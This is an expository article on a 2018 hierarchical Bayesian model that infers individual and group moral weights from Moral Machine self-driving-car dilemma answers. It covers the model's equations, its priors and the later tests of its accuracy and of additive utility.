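# A hierarchical Bayesian model of moral decisions, learned from Moral Machine data

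## The Moral Machine and the theory of moral learning behind the model

The hierarchical moral principles model is a statistical model that estimates how a person weighs one life against another, using a handful of the person's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. It estimates a numerical weight for each feature that might matter to the person, such as whether the possible victims are old, female or crossing on a red light. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model. All seven authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and some had built the Moral Machine, the website that supplied the answers.

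The project is an example of value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices or judgments so that a machine can act on those values. Kim and colleagues saw two problems with using deep learning for this. It often needs millions of human-labeled examples, and critics call the resulting networks black boxes because they are hard to interpret. People, by contrast, learn from few and noisy examples and can give reasons for their moral decisions. Kim and colleagues therefore turned to cognitive science for a model that would need little data and have weights a person could interpret.

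The paper exists in two versions, a preprint from January 2018 and a conference paper. The program of the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in New Orleans (AAAI/ACM, 2018) lists the paper for February 3, a day after an invited talk on the Moral Machine by two of the paper's authors, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad. In the preprint's abstract, Kim and colleagues offer a model of how people make moral decisions and stress that its parameters are interpretable. In the conference abstract, they offer a model "for building moral autonomous vehicles" and add that it can predict how difficult a dilemma is. The difference is mostly in emphasis, since the body of the preprint already describes the work as a step toward a vehicle with human moral values. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the preprint has no method for aggregation, or combining many people's weights into one rule that a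 car could follow. The equations and results below are from the preprint.

Later in 2018, Kim, the lead author, extended this work in a master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*. Kim proposed two Bayesian models and examined how abstraction, the relation between individual and society, and response times each contribute to fast inference.

### The Moral Machine

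The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. Its dilemmas are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers and psychologists vary the details to find out which differences change people's judgments. In one version, the bystander would have to push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley.

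The website replaces the trolley with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, somebody dies either way, and the user clicks on the outcome they think the car should choose. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the three passengers, a child and two adults.

A session consists of 13 such scenarios. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe how the site generates them. Each side of a scenario holds between one and five characters from a set of twenty:

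- a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and an elderly woman
- a large man and a large woman, and male and female athletes, executives and doctors
- a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat

Twelve of the 13 scenarios test six contrasts, with two scenarios for each: humans against pets, higher against lower social value, women against men, young against old, fit against less fit, and more lives against fewer. Gender scenarios set each female character against her male counterpart, such as a female athlete against a male athlete. In scenarios about the number of lives, both sides have the same group of characters, but one side also has extra characters. The thirteenth scenario is random.

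The site also varies which side dies if the car does nothing, whether the choice is between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians have a green light, a red light or no signal. This gives about 26 million possible scenarios, not counting the random one, so hardly any user sees the same scenario twice. For every answer, the site records the response time in seconds and the user's approximate location, from which researchers can infer the country.

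Kim and colleagues report that, as of October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people in over 180 countries. Awad and colleagues, in a study published in *Nature* in October 2018, analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. For each pair of opposite attributes, they computed how much more likely respondents were to spare a character with one than a character with the other, averaging over everything else in the scenes. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. They also favored women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

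Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Its respondents preferred the young and women more strongly than respondents elsewhere did, and had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for lawful over unlawful pedestrians were about equally strong in all three clusters.

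These results show that country, one of the groupings Kim and colleagues propose in their 2018 model, carries information about how people answer. But among the 492,921 respondents who filled in an optional survey, Awad and colleagues found that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had no sizable effect on any of the preferences. Estimating a particular person's trade-offs therefore probably requires that person's own answers. One session has only two scenarios aimed at age and two aimed at gender, which is enough to estimate an average over millions of users but provides very little evidence about any one of them.

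### The theory of moral learning

Children face a similar shortage of evidence, and the 2018 model takes its structure from a theory of how they cope with it. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) observe that a child sees only scattered instances of adults favoring one person over another, yet grows up able to judge cases that nobody in the family has met. They compare this to language, where children hear a limited number of sentences and learn to produce new ones. They propose that children learn a small set of weighted principles and apply them to new cases.

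The theory describes moral choice with utilities, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for someone. A purely selfish agent counts only its own welfare. In the theory, a moral agent's utility includes other people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight for how much that person matters to the agent. The authors call such utilities recursive because the construction can repeat, as when an agent also cares about the people its friends care about.

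No one could learn a separate weight for every person in the world, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive the weights from six kinds of relationship: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (with particular friends or neighbors who cooperate with the agent) and indirect reciprocity (with members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends). Each relationship either holds between two people or does not. A cousin from the same in-group counts as kin, as a group member and as a person, and those three weights add up. Another term covers attachments that no principle explains, such as a child's love for a caregiver. A learner who knows how much someone values kin can immediately predict how that person will treat a newly arrived relative.

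Agents in the theory usually pick the option with the higher utility, so a single choice is evidence of someone's weights but not proof. The learner infers these weights from many choices. It assumes that members of a group have similar weights, and jointly estimates the group's average and each member's weights.

After working out what others value, learners must still settle their own values. In the theory, they do this through two mechanisms. In external alignment, learners move their weights toward those of the people they care about, beginning with a caregiver. In internal alignment, they revise their weights to fit their feelings about a particular person. Huckleberry Finn is one of the theory's examples. His friendship with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, conflicts with the values he grew up with, so he changes those values.

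Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this theory on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. A learner watched up to 2,000 decisions, most of them by its kin and in-group. It soon estimated those agents' weights well but remained unsure about the out-group's. In later simulations, they tracked values across generations, starting with a society that favored kin and in-group. Impartial principles outweighed parochial ones after three generations when 25% of the agents in each generation formed an attachment to another agent chosen at random, but little changed when only 5% did. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed however many attachments formed.

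The simulations involved no human subjects. They show that a learner of this design can recover the weights of agents that follow the same design, but not that children learn this way. The authors call their mathematical choices provisional and think their specific implementation is "unlikely to be fully correct". They also suggest that engineers could build machines that learn human values in the same way, and the 2018 paper takes up part of that suggestion.

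### Inferring weights from a few answers

Bayesian inference is the part of the theory that carries over most directly to the model. It starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible weights before any answers are considered. Each answer then shifts probability toward the weights that would have made it likely, and the resulting probabilities are the posterior. If a respondent saves a boy and lets an elderly man die, for example, weights that favor the young become more probable. Weights that favor the old remain possible, though less probable, because the man may have been crossing on red or the respondent may have clicked carelessly. With more answers, the range of plausible weights narrows.

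With so few answers per person, the estimates depend a good deal on the prior. Assuming that all respondents share the same weights allows their answers to be pooled, which gives plenty of data but ignores individual differences. Treating every respondent as a separate case means estimating 18 weights, the number in the 2018 model, from 13 answers. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that each person's weights scatter around a group norm, and it learns both the norm and the amount of scatter from the members' answers. The group then acts as a prior for each member. A new respondent's estimated weights are still close to the group average after two answers, but they can be far from it after a dozen if the respondent's choices keep differing from those expected of the group.

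### From the theory to the 2018 model

Kim and colleagues kept this hierarchy of persons and groups, and the idea that people choose by adding up weights on abstract concepts. They dropped most of the rest, including the recursive utilities. The value of an outcome is now a weighted sum over the features of the characters on the side that the car spares, and does not depend on those characters' own view of their welfare. They also dropped the extra term for personal attachments and the account of how learners change their own values. The 2018 model infers respondents' values but does not represent a learner with values of its own.

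In the 2017 theory, the weights apply to principles, each of which is a relationship between the person who chooses and the person affected. But Moral Machine users are onlookers, and Awad and colleagues did not vary whether the characters were the respondent's relatives or spouse, so kinship and reciprocity do not apply. Kim and colleagues instead put weights on properties of the characters, such as being old, female or a doctor, and call the weights themselves "moral principles". These weights can be negative, whereas those in the 2017 simulations were all positive and summed to one. Accurate predictions on Moral Machine data can therefore support the use of weighted features and group norms, but they provide almost no evidence about the older theory's claims on kin, reciprocity or moral growth.

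The 2018 paper's main addition is data from human respondents, whose answers can be careless and inconsistent. The earlier data came from simulated agents that obeyed the theory by construction. Kim and colleagues also let the model learn correlations between the weights on different principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had treated these weights as uncorrelated "for simplicity", while noting that in some societies people who put kin first might also put their group first. Kim and colleagues give the example of a culture that values infancy highly and can be expected to value pregnancy highly as well. If the answers show this correlation, a respondent's choice to save a baby is also evidence of how he or she would treat a pregnant woman, before any scenario has included one.

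## How the model infers personal and group weights

From each answer, the model uses a list of who would survive under each option and the option the respondent picked. Kim and colleagues write the choice as $Y$, which is 1 if the respondent makes the car swerve and 0 if the car stays on course. In the dilemma described earlier, swerving saves the three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, and staying on course saves the child and two adults in the car.

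### From characters to features

The model first represents each option $y$ as a character vector, $\Theta_y$, a list of 24 counts describing those the option saves. Twenty are for the twenty characters, and the other four are for circumstances such as crossing on a red light. In the example, the vector for swerving, $\Theta_1$, has a 2 for elderly men, a 1 for elderly women and a 3 for the red light.

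A fixed matrix $A$ then converts the characters into abstract features:

$$\Lambda_y = A\,\Theta_y$$

The matrix has 24 columns, one for each entry in the character vector, and 18 rows, one for each feature. An entry is 1 if the character has the feature and 0 if not. The result, $\Lambda_y$, counts how many survivors have each feature. For example, two elderly men and an elderly woman are counted as three old characters, two male characters and one female character.

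Kim and colleagues print the matrix as a picture and mention only some of the features in their text. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, reprint the matrix, reuse the model and name 18 features:

- male, female, young, old, infancy and pregnancy
- large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless and criminal
- human and non-human
- passenger, legal crossing and illegal crossing
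- intervene, which marks the option of swerving

The main benefit is that characters share features; the reduction from 24 numbers to 18 is modest. If a respondent saves a female doctor and lets a man die, the answer is evidence about the weights on doctors and on women, and the model can use it when the next scenario has a male doctor or a girl.

Sharing features also restricts what the model can represent. If a female doctor differs from a male doctor only in gender, the model has to assign that difference the same value as the one between a female and a male executive, so it cannot fit a respondent who favors women among doctors but not among executives.

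Kim and colleagues chose the features by hand, but other choices are possible. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes Moral Machine scenarios with 23 features, including the total number of characters. New dilemmas can also require a new matrix. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) wrote one with six characters and six features, including self-preservation and kneeling down, to apply the model to a German driving study in virtual reality. Kim and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn the features from data, and they mention the Indian Buffet Process, a statistical method that does not require fixing the number of features in advance.

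### From features to a choice

Each respondent has a list of 18 weights, $w$. The utility of an option is the weighted sum of its features:

$$u(\Theta_y) = w^{\top} A\,\Theta_y = \sum_{d=1}^{18} w_d\,\Lambda_{y,d}$$

$w_d$ is the weight on feature $d$, and $\Lambda_{y,d}$ is the number of survivors with that feature under option $y$. The symbol $\top$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. Suppose a respondent has the following invented weights, and a weight of zero on every other feature.

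| Feature | Invented weight | Count if the car swerves | Count if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Young | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red light | −0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Utility** | | **−0.3** | **1.3** |

Swerving has a utility of 3 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.3, and staying has a utility of 1 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The model turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

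$$P(Y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}, \qquad U = u(\Theta_1) - u(\Theta_0)$$

In this case $U$ is −0.3 − 1.3 = −1.6, so the respondent swerves with a probability of about 0.17. If the two utilities were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

The logistic curve is a modeling choice. It follows from assuming that the respondent's sense of each utility contains random noise that follows a Gumbel distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues analyze both Gumbel noise and normally distributed noise, which gives a slightly different curve.

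Only differences between the options affect the choice. Both options in the example save three humans, so the weight on being human cancels out, however large it is. The model therefore cannot infer that weight from choices in scenarios like this one.

Because utility is a sum, each feature also contributes the same amount regardless of the character's other features. Crossing on red lowers the utility of saving an elderly man by 0.3, and it would do the same for a toddler. Saving a fifth person adds as much as saving a second. This additive utility does not fit a respondent who blames adults for jaywalking but excuses children, and later studies have tested whether that matters for prediction.

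The printed equations have no constant term for swerving. On their own, they imply that a respondent who sees the same kinds of characters on both sides is equally likely to swerve or stay, even if the respondent dislikes intervening. Wiedeman and colleagues list an "intervene" feature that serves as the missing constant. In their simulations, it is always 1 for swerving and 0 for staying, so its weight is added to $U$ in every scenario. With an invented weight of −0.5, the probability of swerving in the example falls from 0.17 to 0.11. The original model probably includes this feature too, since the list has as many features as the 2018 matrix has rows.

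In the 2017 theory, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a separate number, $\beta$, for how reliably an agent picks the better option. At zero the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always chooses the option with the higher utility. The 2018 equations have no $\beta$, so the size of the weights also reflects how reliably a respondent chooses. Doubling every weight in the example lowers the probability of swerving to 0.04 without changing any trade-off between features. Large weights can therefore mean that a respondent cares a great deal or just answers consistently, and someone who clicks at random will seem to have weights near zero. This makes the ratios between one person's weights easier to interpret than the sizes of different people's weights.

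### What one answer reveals

So far the weights were given and the choice was unknown. Inference goes in the other direction. For each possible set of weights, the model computes how probable the respondent's actual answers would have been. This quantity is the likelihood:

$$P(\mathbf{\Theta},\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{w}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_{ti}^{\,y_{ti}}\,(1-p_{ti})^{1-y_{ti}}$$

There are $N$ respondents with $T$ scenarios each, and $\mathbf{w}$ contains all their weights. The logistic function gives $p_{ti}$, the probability that respondent $i$ swerves in scenario $t$, and $y_{ti}$ is 1 if the respondent swerved and 0 if not. The exponents select $p_{ti}$ when $y_{ti}=1$ and $1-p_{ti}$ when $y_{ti}=0$. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are known, so the model ignores effects such as boredom or a respondent trying to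 make up for an earlier choice.

A single answer is weak evidence about a respondent's weights. Suppose the respondent in the example stays on course and saves the passengers. Under the invented weights, this answer has a probability of 0.83. If the weight on the young were 0 instead of 1.0, with the others unchanged, the probability would be 0.65. The answer therefore favors a weight of 1.0 over a weight of 0 by a factor of about 1.3. Swerving would have been more informative because it is the more surprising answer for someone who values the young. It would have favored a weight of 0 by a factor of about 2.1.

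### Borrowing evidence from the group

In the hierarchy, the weights of respondent $i$ come from a normal distribution for the respondent's group $g$:

$$w_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "is distributed as". The group norm, $w^g$, is a list of 18 average weights. The diagonal of the 18 × 18 covariance matrix, $\Sigma^g$, contains the variances, which measure how much group members differ on each feature. The other entries show how pairs of weights vary together. A group can be a country, a culture or a region, and the researchers, not the model, decide who belongs to it.

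A simplified version with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose that the group norm for the young is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between members. One respondent's own answers point to a weight of 3.0, but there are so few of them that this estimate has a variance of 1.0. If both sources of evidence are normally distributed, the best estimate is an average in which each source counts in proportion to one divided by its variance:

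$$\frac{\frac{1}{0.25}\times 1.0 + \frac{1}{1.0}\times 3.0}{\frac{1}{0.25}+\frac{1}{1.0}} = \frac{4+3}{5} = 1.4$$

The respondent's own answers move the estimate up from 1.0, but only a fifth of the way to 3.0. If four times as many answers gave the same result, their variance would fall to about 0.25 and the estimate would rise to 2.0. The group's diversity matters as much as the number of answers. In a group with a variance of 4.0, the original few answers would already give an estimate of 2.6, because an unusual respondent is less surprising there. The full model has no simple formula like this, since yes-or-no answers do not produce an exactly normal likelihood, but it balances the group's weights and the respondent's answers in the same way.

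The model also assumes that weights within a group have a single peak, because it uses a normal distribution. Wiedeman and colleagues think this suits a weight that is the sum of many separate influences, since such sums tend toward a normal distribution, but they doubt that every moral value arises that way. If half of a group strongly favored passengers and half strongly favored pedestrians, the inferred norm would lie in the middle, where it would match hardly any member's view, and the model would pull its estimates for respondents with few answers toward that norm.

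### Learning about one feature from another

The covariance matrix determines how far evidence about one weight carries over to another. Take the weights on infancy, $w_a$, and pregnancy, $w_b$. If the model learns the value of $w_a$, its expectation for $w_b$ becomes

$$E[w_b \mid w_a] = w_b^g + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}\,(w_a - w_a^g)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two weights within the group, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are their standard deviations, the square roots of the variances. Suppose that the spreads are equal and the correlation is 0.8. If a respondent's weight on infancy turns out to be 0.5 above the norm, the expected weight on pregnancy rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The remaining standard deviation of the pregnancy weight falls to 60% of what it was. With a correlation of zero, the infancy answers would leave the pregnancy weight where it was.

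How well this works depends on how accurately the model estimates the correlations. Eighteen features form 153 pairs, and the model has to learn a correlation for each pair from the same answers it uses to learn everything else.

### Priors on the norm and the covariance

The group norm and the covariance matrix are unknown too, so both need priors. Kim and colleagues use

$$w^g \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \Sigma^g), \qquad \Sigma^g \sim \mathrm{LKJ}(\eta = 2)$$

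The prior on the norm is centered on zero, so before any data, a group's expected preference for the young over the old, or for doctors over criminals, is zero.

LKJ stands for Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, who devised the distribution in 2009 to generate random correlation matrices. A larger $\eta$ makes weak correlations more probable. For two weights, $\eta = 1$ makes every correlation between −1 and 1 equally probable. With $\eta = 2$, the probability density of a correlation $\rho$ is proportional to $1-\rho^2$, which is highest at $\rho = 0$ and falls to zero at $\rho = \pm 1$.

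With 18 features, the prior favors weak correlations much more strongly, because the correlations have to be compatible with one another. Each correlation has a prior standard deviation of about 0.22, so a value of 0.8 is very improbable until the answers provide clear evidence for it. Most of this preference for weak correlations comes from the number of features, since setting $\eta = 1$ would raise the standard deviation only to 0.23. The prior does not include a strong link between infancy and pregnancy, though such a link may be intuitive.

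An LKJ distribution covers only the correlations between weights. A full covariance matrix also requires 18 standard deviations, which describe how widely the weights vary. These need their own prior, which the printed equations omit. Sivill reports that Kim and colleagues gave a normal prior with low variance to the standard deviations, which determine how far a respondent's estimate can move from the norm. Sivill tested wider priors, arguing that a narrow one presupposes moral agreement within groups.

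The equations also use one matrix, $\Sigma^g$, to describe both how members differ from their group norm and how far the norm itself is likely to be from zero. This supports the cultural example that Kim and colleagues give, because a correlation between infancy and pregnancy then applies to the group's norm as well as to its members. But it also makes a strong norm unlikely in a group whose members agree closely, even though a group can agree closely on a very strong preference.

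The effect on the norm is the same as adding one imaginary respondent whose weights are all zero. If the weights of four respondents were known exactly, the estimated norm would be their sum divided by five, so it would be 20% closer to zero than their average. With 99 respondents, the difference would be 1%.

The effect on the spread can be larger. Suppose that 99 people have weights on being human that average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The imaginary respondent at zero would be an extreme outlier in this group. Leaving aside the prior on the standard deviations, the best-fitting standard deviation would be about 0.31, three times the true one. The model would underestimate how much these people agree, and a few odd answers would pull an individual's estimate too far from the norm. A separate variance for the prior on the norm would avoid this.

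### Estimating everything together

Bayes' rule combines these parts into the posterior:

$$P(\mathbf{w}, w^g, \Sigma^g \mid \mathbf{\Theta}, \mathbf{Y}) \propto P(\mathbf{\Theta},\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{w})\;P(\mathbf{w}\mid w^g,\Sigma^g)\;P(w^g)\;P(\Sigma^g)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The factors on the right-hand side are, from left to right, the likelihood of the answers, the probability of the personal weights given the group, the prior on the norm, and the prior on the covariance matrix. The prior on the norm also depends on the covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$.

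The model has to estimate the members' weights, the group norm, and the group's diversity jointly. The norm depends on the members' weights, and the estimate of each member's weights depends on the norm and the diversity. When one respondent chooses to save a child, the model therefore raises its estimate of that respondent's weight on the young and slightly raises the group norm, which slightly changes the estimates for everyone else in the group.

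Kim and colleagues illustrate this with 99 randomly sampled respondents from Denmark, who gave 1,287 answers. The model has to estimate 18 weights for each respondent, or 1,782 in all, along with 18 average weights, 18 standard deviations and 153 correlations. These 1,971 unknowns outnumber the answers, each of which is only a choice between two options. The answers alone could not determine the weights, so the model also relies on the group distribution and the priors. It produced a norm for the Danish sample and visibly different weights for the three respondents shown as examples in the paper.

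The posterior covers every combination of these numbers, and there are two common ways to summarize it. Sivill reports that Kim and colleagues used the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable combination. Sivill's own implementation used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of plausible combinations and so shows how uncertain each weight is. A MAP estimate alone does not show this uncertainty, which can be large for a respondent with only a few answers. In hierarchical models, the MAP estimate can also make the members of a group look more alike than they are.

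## How well the model predicts choices, and which assumptions hold up

The Danish example illustrates the model's output but does not test it. With only 13 noisy answers per person, Kim and colleagues' three profiles could look different even if the respondents had the same weights. Individual weights are more convincing if they help predict answers that were not used to fit the model, and the researchers check whether they do in the preprint's second exercise.

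### The prediction test

Kim and colleagues sampled 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers, 130,000 in all. They fitted the model to samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents. For each respondent, the model learned from the first eight answers and predicted the other five. The largest sample therefore had 1,024 answers for training and 640 for testing.

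Eight answers give the model incomplete information about a person. For example, a session has two scenarios that focus on age, and if the order is random, both are among the last five about one time in eight. The model then has to predict those two choices from the person's answers to other kinds of scenarios and from the group norm.

Kim and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones:

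- Benchmark 1 has one set of 24 weights, on the characters and circumstances themselves, for all respondents.
- Benchmark 2 has one set of 18 weights, on the abstract features, for all respondents.
- Benchmark 3 has a separate set of 18 weights for each respondent but no group norm.

The full model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate as the number of respondents grew. Benchmark 3 did not improve, because it models each person's answers independently of everyone else's. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies and interpret the gaps between the curves, but do not state the values in the text.

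The paper attributes the gap between the first two benchmarks to abstraction. Benchmark 1 can represent everything Benchmark 2 can, since each character's weight can be the sum of the weights on its features. Any advantage of Benchmark 2 must therefore come from needing less data, and should shrink as more respondents are added.

The researchers attribute the full model's lead over Benchmark 2 to individual weights, and its lead over Benchmark 3 to the group hierarchy. But the full model also learns how the weights vary together, which neither benchmark does, so each comparison changes more than one thing. Comparing the full model with a hierarchical model that leaves out these correlations would have shown whether learning them improves the predictions.

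The main limitation of the test is that it treats each random sample of respondents as one group, so it shows that pooling people helps but not whether countries or cultures are the right groups. To check that, one could fit the same respondents twice, first grouped by country and then shuffled into random groups of the same sizes. Grouping by country would probably help somewhat, given the regional differences that Awad and colleagues found. But those are differences between averages, so the gain in predicting any one person could be small.

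### Response times

In the third exercise, Kim and colleagues studied how long people took to answer. They sampled 1,727 respondents from the United States, who gave 22,451 answers. They left out any answer that took more than 120 seconds, since users could walk away and return later. They inferred each respondent's weights, computed the probability $p$ that the respondent would swerve, and defined the certainty of the decision as $|p-0.5|$. A probability of 0.17, as in the earlier worked example, gives a certainty of 0.33.

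On average, respondents answered faster when the model's predictions were more certain. Kim and colleagues attribute this to dilemmas taking longer to resolve when the two options have nearly equal utilities. The model did not use response times to estimate its weights, so this pattern is some independent evidence that its utilities capture part of how people decide.

Other explanations are possible. Scenarios with ten characters take longer to read than scenarios with two, and reading time may be related to certainty. Differences between people could also produce the pattern, even if nobody slows down on hard dilemmas. Respondents who answer consistently get larger weights and therefore higher certainties, and they may also tend to be quick.

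Kim and colleagues also suggest using response times as evidence about the weights, an idea Kim took up in the master's thesis. A quick answer would indicate a large difference in utility between the two options, and a slow answer that conflicts with a person's other choices might be a mistake.

In a related project, *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. A large difference in utility makes the evidence reach a threshold sooner. In the simplest version, the probability of each choice is still a logistic function of the utility difference, but the model also predicts how long the decision takes. They trained a version with weights on abstract features, using 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents. They report that it predicts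 both choices and reaction times, but their one-page abstract gives no accuracy figures.

### Sivill's tests of the priors and features

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the weights and tested the predictions on data from the same source. Sivill instead used data from Faulhaber and colleagues' German virtual-reality driving study, which 201 of 216 participants completed. Each participant faced 24 test scenarios, driving at 36 miles per hour and choosing between two lanes with people in the way. The possible victims varied in age and number, and some scenarios put the participant's own life at stake.

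The model correctly predicted 82% of the choices it had not seen. It outperformed both a version without the group hierarchy and a model that weighted every feature equally. But the task was probably easier than predicting Moral Machine answers, because with only six weights per person, Sivill had four answers for each weight, while a Moral Machine session provides less than one answer per weight.

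Sivill was mainly interested in how much the results depend on the priors. Accuracy was highest when the parameter $\eta$ of the LKJ prior was 1 instead of 2, which makes strong correlations between weights more likely under the prior. With six features, this change raises the prior standard deviation of each correlation from 0.33 to 0.38. With the original 18 features, it barely affects the prior, so it probably matters less there.

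The prior on how much people differ from the group norm also affected accuracy. Sivill replaced the original narrow normal prior on the standard deviations with a half-Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero but has a long tail. At the scale Sivill chose, half the probability is on standard deviations above 10. This prior is very loose, since a utility difference of 3 is enough to make a choice 95% certain. Accuracy improved significantly, which suggests that the original prior pulled participants too strongly toward the norm, at least in this dataset.

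Sivill also tried replacing the normal distributions of the weights and norms with Student-t distributions, which allow more people to be far from the average. A model with all the changes reached the highest accuracy on a single split of the data, but the half-Cauchy version gave the most consistent results across splits. The case for loosening the priors on the spread is therefore stronger than the case for replacing the normal distribution.

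Another change used what participants said about their principles. After driving, they had rated their agreement with general statements on a scale from one to seven. One statement was that protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. Sivill placed the center of each person's prior halfway between the group norm and the person's stated principles, $\phi_i$:

$$w_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}\left(\frac{w^g+\phi_i}{2},\ \Sigma^g\right)$$

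This version reached 85.5%, the highest accuracy in the article, though the results varied a lot between splits. Sivill takes the variation to mean that some people follow their stated rules more closely than others. Another possibility is that some participants adjusted their ratings to match their choices, since they rated the statements after choosing. A survey given before the drive would better test whether stated principles predict behavior.

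Finally, Sivill applied the model to a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks. Hayakawa and colleagues had given these dilemmas to 224 people. There was no obvious list of features for such different situations, so Sivill tried lists of different lengths. Accuracy rose as the list grew to seven features and then fell. With eleven features the model did not converge, meaning the sampling procedure never settled on stable estimates. Sivill's explanation is that the model works poorly with sparse features, which are absent from most of the dilemmas.

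This is a serious problem for extending the method, because richer dilemmas seem to need more features. Kim and colleagues had hoped that a model could learn principles in one domain and apply them in another. Sivill fitted new weights to the new dilemmas, so the idea remains untested.

### Additive utility on millions of decisions

A very large dataset makes it easier to check the assumption that features simply add up. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their pooled models use a single set of weights for all respondents. They trained each model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. To estimate how predictable the choices are, they also trained a neural network with three hidden layers, which can combine the inputs in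 any way.

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | The same weight for every character | 57.1% |
| Animals vs. people | One weight for humans and one for animals | 63.0% |
| Character weights | A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| With penalties | Character weights, plus penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| With problem types | The same, plus six types of dilemma | 77.1% |
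| Neural network | Any combination of the inputs | 77.4% |

The additive model with penalties is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the neural network, so assuming that utility is additive lowers accuracy only slightly on average. But the model is badly wrong in some kinds of dilemma. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and swerving would kill a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of respondents save the woman. The additive model predicts 41%, and the neural network predicts 80%.

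The additive model fails because saving the woman incurs penalties for both swerving and illegal crossing, which together outweigh the difference in value between a pregnant woman and a cat. The model's prediction corresponds to a utility difference of about −0.4, and the actual choices to about 1.3. Respondents seem to care much less about swerving and traffic lights when choosing between a human and an animal. The model makes a similar error with age. When the car is heading for a man and swerving would kill a boy, with no crossing signal, 11% of respondents save the man, but the model predicts 42%.

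Agrawal and colleagues corrected for this by adding inputs that indicate which of the Moral Machine's six contrasts a dilemma involves, such as humans against animals or old against young. With these additions, the model predicted choices almost as well as the neural network. The additions also violate additive utility as Kim and colleagues define it, because the value of saving one group now depends on who is in the other.

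The same researchers used 15,226,477 decisions in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019). They looked for dilemmas in which a simple model disagreed with a neural network, and added features to the simple model until the two performed about equally. They compared the simple model with the network rather than with the raw data because the raw data can be misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice, so the first figure is probably noise. The final model, which includes combinations of up to three features, reached 76.8% accuracy, the same as the network.

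Agrawal and colleagues then recruited 2,086 people online to test three of the patterns they had found, registering their hypotheses in advance:

- **Criminals:** participants saved criminals from being killed in place of a dog less often than they saved other humans.
- **Children crossing illegally:** participants excused a child on its own more readily than a child with an adult.
- **Missing signals:** when the car was heading for a man or a large person and there was no signal, participants treated him or her almost like someone crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

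These experiments confirm most of the predicted patterns, but some are weaker evidence against additive utility than others. A negative weight on being a criminal would also explain the first result. The third result could come partly from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose a person's utility is 1.5 below the alternative's when there is no signal, and a green light raises it by 1.5 while a red light lowers it by 1.5. The probability of saving the person is then 50% on green, 18% with no signal and 5% on red. The probability with no signal is much closer to the probability on red, even though the utilities are additive.

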